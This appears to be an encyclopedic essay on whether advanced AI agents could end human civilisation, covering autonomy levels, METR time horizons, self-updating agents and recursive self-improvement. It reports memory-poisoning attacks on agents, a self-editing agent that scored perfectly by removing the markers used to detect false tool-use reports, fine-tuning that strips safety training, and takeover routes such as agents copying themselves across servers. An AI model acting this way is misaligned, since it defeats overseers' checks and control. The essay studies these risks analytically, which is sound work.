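# Could advanced AI agents destroy human civilisation? Competition, restraint and safety measures

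## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and buy goods, and some researchers fear that more advanced ones could bring human civilisation to an end. As early as 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, although the machines in it never take control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

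*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025), by Yang and Zhai of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, ends by answering some blunt questions, the last of which is whether AI agents will destroy human civilisation. Their four-sentence answer says the possibility "cannot be dismissed". They argue that existing models already outdo the average person in many fields, and that once agents have bodies, autonomy and the ability to update themselves, their influence on the world will match or exceed that of humans. They add that "expecting restraint may be unrealistic" where intelligences compete, so people need strong safety measures and governance. Yang and Zhai call their answers preliminary speculation.

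The argument has three steps:

1. AI agents with embodiment, autonomy and self-updating will influence events as much as humans do, or more.
2. Competition makes it unrealistic to expect restraint.
3. Humanity therefore needs robust safety measures and governance.

Embodiment means an AI system's ability to act directly on the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. A self-updating agent changes its own memory, instructions, code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or helps to build its successor. Restraint means forgoing an available advantage to reduce a danger. Yang and Zhai write "when" agents gain these abilities, so the premise about influence also includes a forecast that somebody will build such agents and release them.

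### Agents, autonomy, influence and alignment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as AI that plans towards goals, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Suppose a customer wants a winter coat for under £150 by Friday. A chatbot would suggest a few, while an agent would search the shops, rule out any that cannot deliver in time, fill in the address and pay. Big retailers are adopting shopping agents, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, and technology experts advise people to think twice before handing over a credit card.

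Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person choosing or approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If the customer is an approver, the shopping agent asks her before it pays, but if she is an observer, it may buy the coat and she may learn of it only afterwards. The same software can work either way, so Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Researchers often blur the two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high score can be mistaken for evidence of autonomy.

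Influence is how much an actor's choices change what happens in the world. It depends on access at least as much as on skill. The shopping agent can spend money only because it has the credit card, and without the card it could influence purchases only through its advice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that cognitive ability does not by itself confer physical, economic or political power, although even a text-only system can have indirect influence if people act on what it recommends. Influence also grows with the number of users, so a mediocre agent that chooses for ten million households would have more influence over retailing than a brilliant one with a single user.

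Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. If a user asks for a cheap coat and an agent finds one for £20 from a fraudulent seller, the agent has done what the user literally asked but not what the user intended. Developers and users can also want different things. An agent that steers users towards shops that pay its developer may be doing what the developer intended.

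In December 2026, agents can do much harder things than shopping. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people took to complete it. On its original scale, the length of task that leading models could finish doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities are getting harder to measure. In computer security, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. The models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and when Hong (2026), in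 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee.

### The principles behind the premises

To support the claim about influence, Yang and Zhai cite their Principles V and VI. Principle V is that agents and people share one physical world and change each other in it. Agents will help to grow food, run homes and plan cities. AI tutors will shape part of what children know and value, and AI-generated media will influence public debate. People trained the early systems, and Yang and Zhai expect people to learn increasingly from the later ones. These points make broad influence likely, but they do not show that it would rival humanity's, because Yang and Zhai do not compare the two.

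Principle VI concerns whose interests the agents serve. If agents work for people, conflicts between agents mirror conflicts between people, as when two applicants use AI to polish their CVs for the same job, or two companies send agents to bid for one contract. If agents aim at their own survival, Yang and Zhai picture humans and AI as two species competing for money, computing power and the authority to make decisions. They argue under Principle III, however, that survival-driven machines are unlikely to predominate because they have little economic use and carry considerable risk. The rest of their analysis assumes that most agents will follow human goals.

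Principle IV treats an agent's decision as a constrained optimisation problem. In symbols, the agent picks the action *x* that gives the highest value of some objective *f(x)*, from the set *S* of actions open to it. Taking away permissions shrinks *S* to a smaller set *S′*, and the best option in a smaller set can never beat the best in the larger one:

max *f* over *S′* ≤ max *f* over *S*

Limits on autonomy can therefore reduce performance, which gives competitors a reason to loosen them. Yang and Zhai distinguish autonomy as a capability (the agent could decide well alone) from autonomy as a right (somebody lets it decide alone), and their principle is about the right. Whoever grants that right accepts responsibility for the results, as a car owner does when letting an AI drive. However, the inequality holds for *f*, the objective the agent actually has, which may leave out something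 people care about. If it does, a larger set of actions also contains more ways to score well while doing harm, as in the £20 coat example.

Under Principle VIII, society must balance efficiency against safety in deciding how far agents replace people, and legislators and regulators should set thresholds for replacement in essential institutions. The main worry here is the loss of human skill. Yang and Zhai warn that human expertise in programming could decay if technology companies employed only AI programmers.

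Yang and Zhai cite Principles IV and VIII in the sentence about restraint, but those principles explain why limiting agents has drawbacks and why society should regulate them. Neither shows that restraint is unrealistic. Principle X, which requires agents to respect humanity's continuation, comes closer. In discussing it, they warn that if society values short-term novelty and efficiency over long-term safety, imitation could spread hazardous designs. This is a conditional warning about people, with no data behind it, so the premise about restraint needs support from outside the paper.

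### Whose restraint?

"Restraint" could refer to developers and states, or to the agents. A developer shows restraint by delaying a model that might win customers from a rival, and a state by keeping humans in charge of a weapon that would react faster without them. Evidence about whether they will do such things comes from what companies and governments have done under pressure, formal models of races, and the record of agreements on other dangerous technologies.

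An agent shows restraint when it declines extra money, computing power or continued operation that would help it reach its goal. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on trained systems and from theory about goals, including the argument that natural selection among agents would favour those with less restraint. Treaties and company histories are almost irrelevant to this kind of restraint.

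Developers and their agents can differ in restraint. A cautious company could train an agent that grabs resources in situations nobody tested, and a reckless government could field an agent that obeys perfectly. The remedies also differ. Where agents lack restraint, engineers can limit their permissions, monitor their behaviour and keep the means to shut them down. Where developers lack it, they will tend to weaken these measures if the measures slow them down, unless a common rule binds every competitor at once.

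If competition ruled out all restraint, nobody would adopt the governance that Yang and Zhai call for, because a government that adopts a common rule is exercising restraint, and so is a company that obeys one when it could cheat. Their argument works better with the weaker claim that developers will rarely hold back alone, but might do so if their rivals had to as well. Much of the case for governance depends on whether that claim is true, which is an empirical question.

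### From influence to destruction

The argument that powerful agents could destroy civilisation depends on a further premise, that they would use their influence in ways that ruin human prospects and that people would fail to stop them. Great influence does not by itself imply great harm. For example, farmers and water engineers have enormous influence over whether people live or die, and civilisation depends on their using it.

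*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) had already supplied that premise in a fuller version of the argument. It describes three ways an agent could acquire bad goals. Somebody malicious could build them in. The reward signal used in training could fail to capture what developers want, so that the system pursues the letter of the objective. Or the agent could pursue the wrong thing in situations that its training data left out. Control might then fail, because a skilled agent could win people's trust, acquire money, form alliances, copy itself across servers or exploit security holes in the systems that run banks and supply chains.

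Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors also describe a route that needs no scheming by the agents, in which people "freely" hand influence to them. As agents become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries that insist on checking each decision may lose to those that do not. Competition is the main driver of this route, but handing over influence would not destroy civilisation unless the agents then acted badly or people found that they could not take the roles back. The paper is a consensus statement by prominent researchers about what could happen, and it does not estimate how likely any of this is.

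The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have or can gain the access to do damage. Yang and Zhai's premises address capability and, through competition, deployment, but Yang and Zhai say little about propensity. They accept that criminals will build harmful agents, but they generally expect most agents to serve human interests, which weakens the case for the catastrophe they decline to dismiss. A reader who shares that expectation can accept both premises and still think destruction improbable.

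### Three outcomes

"Destroy human civilisation" could mean several things, and Yang and Zhai do not choose among them. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of this. People live scattered across the planet and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an argument for extinction has to explain why every surviving group would die.
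- **Irreversible collapse of civilisation:** people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries does not count if recovery remains possible, and recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** humanity loses any real say over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people survive and live in comfort.

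Disempowerment is the least familiar of these, partly because it needs no disaster. Officials and managers could hand decisions to automated systems one at a time, each for a good reason, until the institutions people might use to object or reverse course no longer worked. People delegate constantly and keep the power to revoke, so delegation amounts to disempowerment only if they lose that power permanently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise treats extinction as only one possible result of an irrecoverable loss of control, alongside dystopia and the complete marginalisation of humanity.

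Sienicki and Sienicki put the relationship into a formula. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, and *Q* the chance of avoiding all three once *C* has happened. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The formula comes without numbers, but invented ones show how it works. If a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and humanity then had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding all three outcomes, the first term would be 1 per cent. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe had a 4 per cent chance, the total would be 5 per cent, and someone who looked only for catastrophes would miss most of the risk.

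The three outcomes also differ in how much they require beyond the premise about influence. If agents came to have far more influence than humans and nobody could reverse it, humans would already be close to permanent disempowerment. Extinction would require much more, because something would have to make the agents' actions lethal to people, and every defence and refuge would have to fail.

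## How autonomy, self-updating and physical reach add to an AI agent's influence

A hospital's chief pharmacist has a lot of influence over what patients take, and it comes from six sources: skill (she knows which drugs work), permission to act (she may sign orders), money and access (she has a budget and the keys to the stores), persistence (she comes back every day), numbers (a staff of 30 carries out her decisions), and trust (doctors act on her word without checking it). If the hospital withdrew her right to sign, she could still shape its purchases through advice. If the doctors also stopped trusting her, her knowledge of drugs would have almost no effect. The sources multiply more than they add, because losing certain ones can cancel the rest. Firms draw on the same six, with more people and money, and they can outlive their founders.

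An AI agent's skill comes largely from its model. Autonomy gives it permission to act on its own, self-updating lets what it has learned affect what it does later, and embodiment gives it access to the physical world. The number of copies depends on how many a company will pay to run, and how much the agent is trusted depends on the people who deal with it.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much control the AI model has over what a program does. A hypothetical manufacturer that uses a language model to help buy machine parts can illustrate their scale.

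| Level | What the model decides | Example in the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises a supplier's quote, and a buyer reads the summary |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | It marks each quote "routine" or "needs a manager" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | It picks the price-lookup tool and fills in the part number |
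| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It compares prices and emails suppliers until it judges the order complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program to connect to a supplier's system that nobody gave it a tool for |

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that risk rises with each level because people hand over more control. Errors also compound. A simple processor that misreads a quote produces one bad summary, which the buyer may notice, while a multi-step agent builds its later steps on the misreading. If an agent gets each step right with independent probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish a 100-step job correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, but when nobody approves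 the steps, they must do so without human help.

The scale describes control over a program, but influence depends on what the program is connected to. A router that sorts a national bank's loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" has a great deal of influence even though it sits one level from the bottom, while an agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed test computer has almost none.

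In late 2026, coding agents reach the top level in one sense, because they routinely write and run new programs. However, Mitchell and her co-authors reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", and companies usually confine their agents to certain files, accounts and budgets. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) prefer a three-level scale from 1990: a system achieves objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. Most commercial agents belong at the middle level, because they revise their plans but people set their goals.

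OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents all day, often in several sessions at once. The company says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. In Yang and Zhai's terms, these agents have plenty of autonomy as a capability but much less as a right.

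### How long a task an agent can finish

How much permission an agent can usefully hold depends on how reliably it finishes what it starts. The best-known evidence is the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating success to task length. In a simple form, the curve is

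P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, a value chosen only for illustration. The agent would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

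The horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They can also fail at tasks shorter than their horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

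Horizons grew quickly in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. According to her March post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the leading model's horizon was about five hours in January, and its successor's was soon measured at about 12.

The uncertainty was large, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November METR had added much longer tasks and found that recent models could finish ones that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

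Statisticians trust the trend in time horizons more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

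The larger problem is that METR's original tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times know only as much about the background as a new hire would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead.

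The success rates of OpenAI's agents also vary by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). An agent with these success rates could still sometimes complete a job of several days. But a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs to know how often it fails, and a 46 per cent success rate would not be good enough for most kinds of office work.

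### Memory, instructions and weights

An agent's work on its successor mainly affects the speed of AI research. The other forms of self-updating, which change the agent's memory, its instructions and tools, or its weights, all weaken the evidence from earlier safety tests. An agent's behaviour depends on these three things as well as on the situation it faces, and a safety test tries many situations while keeping the other three fixed. After an update changes any of them, the earlier results apply only to the extent that the tested behaviour stayed the same. Yang and Zhai's claim that access to a model's parameters makes its decisions largely predictable and reproducible is therefore true only of a frozen version.

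Saved memory is the most common form of self-updating. The agent writes notes to a file or database, and its software later gives the relevant ones to the model along with the new task. ChatGPT has been able to remember details across conversations since 2024, and coding agents such as Claude Code can keep notes on a project from one session to the next. Yang and Zhai describe chat assistants as dormant between prompts and say that conversations don't change the model lastingly unless developers train on them. Saved notes get around part of that limitation without changing the model's weights.

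Stored memories also give an attacker a place to leave instructions. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) planted malicious entries in the memories or reference databases of three agents, one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that handled health records. The attacks succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on average, even though fewer than one entry in a thousand was malicious. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by no more than one per cent, so a routine check would probably have missed the attack. Testing an agent with an empty memory reveals little about how it will behave after six months of reading strangers' emails.

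An agent can become more skilled by editing its own instructions and tools, even if its model stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. It starts with a simple coding agent that proposes a change to its own code, such as a better way to view or edit files. The software tests the altered agent on programming problems, adds working versions to an archive and picks some of them to modify again. After 80 rounds, the success rate on a set of real software faults rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The researchers ran everything in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In one experiment, they asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false reports. Self-editing can therefore disable a safety check, as well as make its earlier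 results out of date.

Of the ways to update an agent, changing its weights alters it most deeply, and people still control most of these changes. In 2025 the software company Cursor described how it often retrains and re-releases the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions users accept. One resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model had a larger role in its own training. It read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. It then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. As the updates accumulated, it answered questions about earlier passages less accurately.

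Safety training can fade in a similar way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. Retraining on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though by less. Developers can test each new version before release if they make only a few a year, but this would be much harder if every customer's agent updated itself every night.

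Self-updating adds to an AI agent's influence mainly because copies can share updates. If one purchasing agent finds that a supplier always delivers late, a hundred others can have that information a moment later, whereas a hundred human buyers would have to be told and remember it. Copies can share false information just as fast.

### Physical reach, with and without a body

Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly to repeat movements that engineers programmed. Surgeons usually steer the robots used in operating theatres. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are now putting language models into robots. This helps robots understand instructions but does not by itself teach them physical tasks such as folding a shirt. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it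 had not yet learned.

Driverless cars are further along, and Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Each car has little influence because it goes where its passenger asks, but the fleet runs on the same company's software, so one bad update could affect every car. Autonomous weapons give software the most dangerous kind of physical access. Mitchell and her co-authors describe systems that can attack targets without meaningful human control.

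An agent without a body can still affect the physical world through people. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and emailed Andon Labs' staff when the shelves needed filling. People still did the physical work even though the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. An agent's advice can also have physical effects. Yang and Zhai imagine a city asking an agent whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. An agent designed to value its own operation might favour the station because it needs electricity but not clean air. If the council took the advice, human workers would cut down the trees.

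An AI agent could also affect the physical world without a robot, by controlling networked machines. In December 2015, human hackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. An agent with the same access and skill could have done the same. The distributors restored supply within hours by sending engineers to work the equipment by hand, which would have been harder if the companies had removed the manual controls or their staff had forgotten how to use them.

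### One purchasing agent under two arrangements

The manufacturer's agent might prepare 50 orders a day, worth £1,000 each on average. Under the first arrangement, a buyer approves every order and the company erases the agent's notes each evening. The agent handles £50,000 of orders a day but cannot spend any of that money without approval. It still has some influence, because it chooses which three suppliers the buyer sees. If the buyer is busy and approves everything, the agent is in effect making most of the decision, whatever the company's rules are.

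Under the second arrangement, the agent may place any order below £5,000 without approval, it keeps its notes, and the company runs 20 copies that share them. Together the copies place 1,000 orders a day, worth £1 million in total. The model is the same as in the first arrangement and would score the same on a test of skill, so its greater influence comes entirely from being allowed to order without approval, keeping its notes and running as many copies.

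Suppose a dishonest supplier emails the agent to say that a rival has gone bankrupt. Under the first arrangement, the buyer may know this is false, and the note disappears that evening anyway. Under the second, it enters the shared memory, all 20 copies stop ordering from the rival, and a healthy firm could lose a major customer before anyone at the manufacturer notices. Ordinary, independent errors would do less harm, even if they were frequent. If two per cent of orders went wrong this way, the manufacturer would have 20 bad orders a day spread across many suppliers, and no single firm would suffer much.

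The second arrangement also becomes harder to undo. After a year, suppliers may write their quotes to suit the agent, and the buyers who knew them may have moved to other jobs. The company can still revoke the agent's authority in an afternoon, but it would then have to find people to place 1,000 orders a day. It could reduce the danger at the start by capping total spending, giving each copy its own memory and checking a random sample of orders, though these measures would slow it down somewhat.

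Running copies of an agent also costs money, especially for demanding work. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Forecasts that involve a million expert agents should therefore consider who would pay for them.

### How fast organisations change

A manager had to choose the second arrangement, and perhaps an auditor, an insurer and a lawyer had to accept it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they disagree with people who think superintelligence would remove every obstacle to its use, a view they attribute to many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the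 industry's strongest critics.

Medicine is the main example Kapoor and his co-authors use. Even if AI found promising drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Researchers could look for ways to speed up trials, but somebody would have to redesign them. Kapoor and his co-authors also point out that self-driving cars meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. This example supports their argument well, because adoption lags even though the capability exists. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything without behaving like a separate species.

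They also doubt some claims about capability. In their tests, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Their argument is strongest for influence that organisations grant deliberately, as when a hospital lets an agent prescribe or a bank lets one lend. It is weaker where one person can adopt an agent without asking anybody. OpenAI's researchers changed their daily work within a year, and a programmer can install a coding agent in under an hour. Criminals don't need institutional approval, and neither would an agent that broke into a power company's network. Slow institutions also delay influence without necessarily limiting how large it becomes. Even if Kapoor and his co-authors are right about bottlenecks, agents could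 still match human influence eventually, though people would have more time to prepare.

### What "human-level influence" could mean

Yang and Zhai do not say which agents would match or exceed which humans in influence. They could mean that one agent matches one ordinary person, but a system that recommends videos to hundreds of millions of people probably did that years ago, without being an agent in any strong sense. They could mean that one agent matches a head of government, which is far harder because most of a leader's influence comes from an office that other people agree to obey. Or they could mean that all agents together match all people together, which is the most important comparison for the fate of civilisation and the hardest to make.

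Part of the difficulty is deciding whose influence an action reflects. If a manager tells the purchasing agent to buy 500 bolts from a named supplier, the order reflects the manager's choice. If she tells it to keep the factory running and it picks the supplier, the agent's choice matters too. One way to make this precise is to ask how much an outcome *Y* would change if the actor chose differently:

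influence = max |E[*Y* | *a*] − E[*Y* | *a′*]|

Here *a* and *a′* are any two actions available to the actor, and E is the average result once everyone else has responded. By this measure, an agent that could place a ruinous order has little influence if the finance department would cancel the order within the hour, but a great deal if nobody would notice until the parts arrived.

Nobody appears to have measured the influence of AI agents as a whole. METR measures the difficulty of tasks, and OpenAI measures how often its agents finish them. Companies could get closer by recording how much money their agents may commit without approval, how many of the agents' decisions people overturn, and how long a reversal takes. These figures would need careful interpretation, since a low rate of overturned decisions could mean either that the agent chooses well or that reviewers have stopped reading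 its decisions.

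## How AI that helps to build AI could speed the growth of its abilities

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and these agents affect how good the next ones will be. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree that this is certain. In their models, even fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become hard enough to find or some other input runs short.

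### The loop and its bottlenecks

Suppose a researcher thinks a new way of filtering training text would produce a better model. Somebody has to write the filter, train a small model on the filtered text, compare it with one trained in the usual way and work out whether the difference is real. If it is, the team repeats the test on a larger scale and may use the filter in the next big training run. Agents now do much of the coding and some of the analysis. The new model then does the same jobs in developing its successor, a little better or more cheaply.

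Speeding up one step of a project can speed up the whole project by much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding, four of waiting for experiments and two of deciding what to try and reviewing results. If coding became eight times as fast, the project would still take six and a half weeks. Even if coding were instant, it would take six.

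Experiments need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, they would face long waits for its chips. More chips would let researchers run more experiments at once, but some delays would remain because some experiments can't be designed until an earlier one has produced a result. Human review can also become the slowest step if people insist on understanding each change.

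Ideas may get harder to find as well. Economists have found that research productivity has fallen in many industries, which have kept growing by putting more effort into research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate when each improvement takes more work, as long as the amount of work done grows faster.

If AI helps with only part of the work of building AI, its abilities may grow quickly for a short time and then slow down. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost £50 million, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from £100 million to £55 million. Another tenfold improvement in the same process lowers the total only to £50.5 million.

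### A simple model of acceleration

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be all the research done so far. The model assumes that

*A* = *R*^*r*

and that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to *A*. The exponent *r* is the return to research: when *R* rises by one per cent, *A* rises by about *r* per cent.

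To double *A*, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is now twice as good and works twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

| Return to research, *r* | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for five doublings if the first takes 12 months |
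|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | About 118 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | About 40 months |

Growth speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. When *r* is 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five years, a sign that it must stop applying at some point. It leaves out the limits that chips, electricity and the time needed for experiments would impose.

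Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, *r*, at about 1, the boundary between a slowdown and an explosion. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, taking efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year. Both figures are uncertain. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those extremes imply an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1, so the published figures are compatible with anything from a rapid slowdown to an explosion.

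Research effort is no easier to measure. Companies' staff counts include many people who are not researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the estimate assumes, *r* is lower. The method also assumes steady growth, so it would become less reliable when growth began to accelerate.

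The simple model makes the generous assumption that AI twice as good does research twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues test this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, but their rough estimate is 9 per cent. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency increases research effort by only half, and if *r* is 1, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before.

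By this estimate, software improvements alone would not keep progress accelerating in 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. The 9 per cent figure is based on how much faster engineers say AI makes them. Their answers range from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about four times in figures that Anthropic published for one of its models. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI attracts from customers and investors. That money pays for more chips, which can keep progress fast even if the software loop is too weak to do so.

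### Measurements from inside the companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to see whether the loop has begun to speed up AI progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

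Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the main measurement, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

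METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that is right, and the pace has doubled, Anthropic without AI's help would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. The staff are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers reported early signs of such contributions. AI can therefore start to accelerate research well before it runs the research.

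Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with otherwise no change of pace, could explain the progress seen in released models alone. That explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are included.

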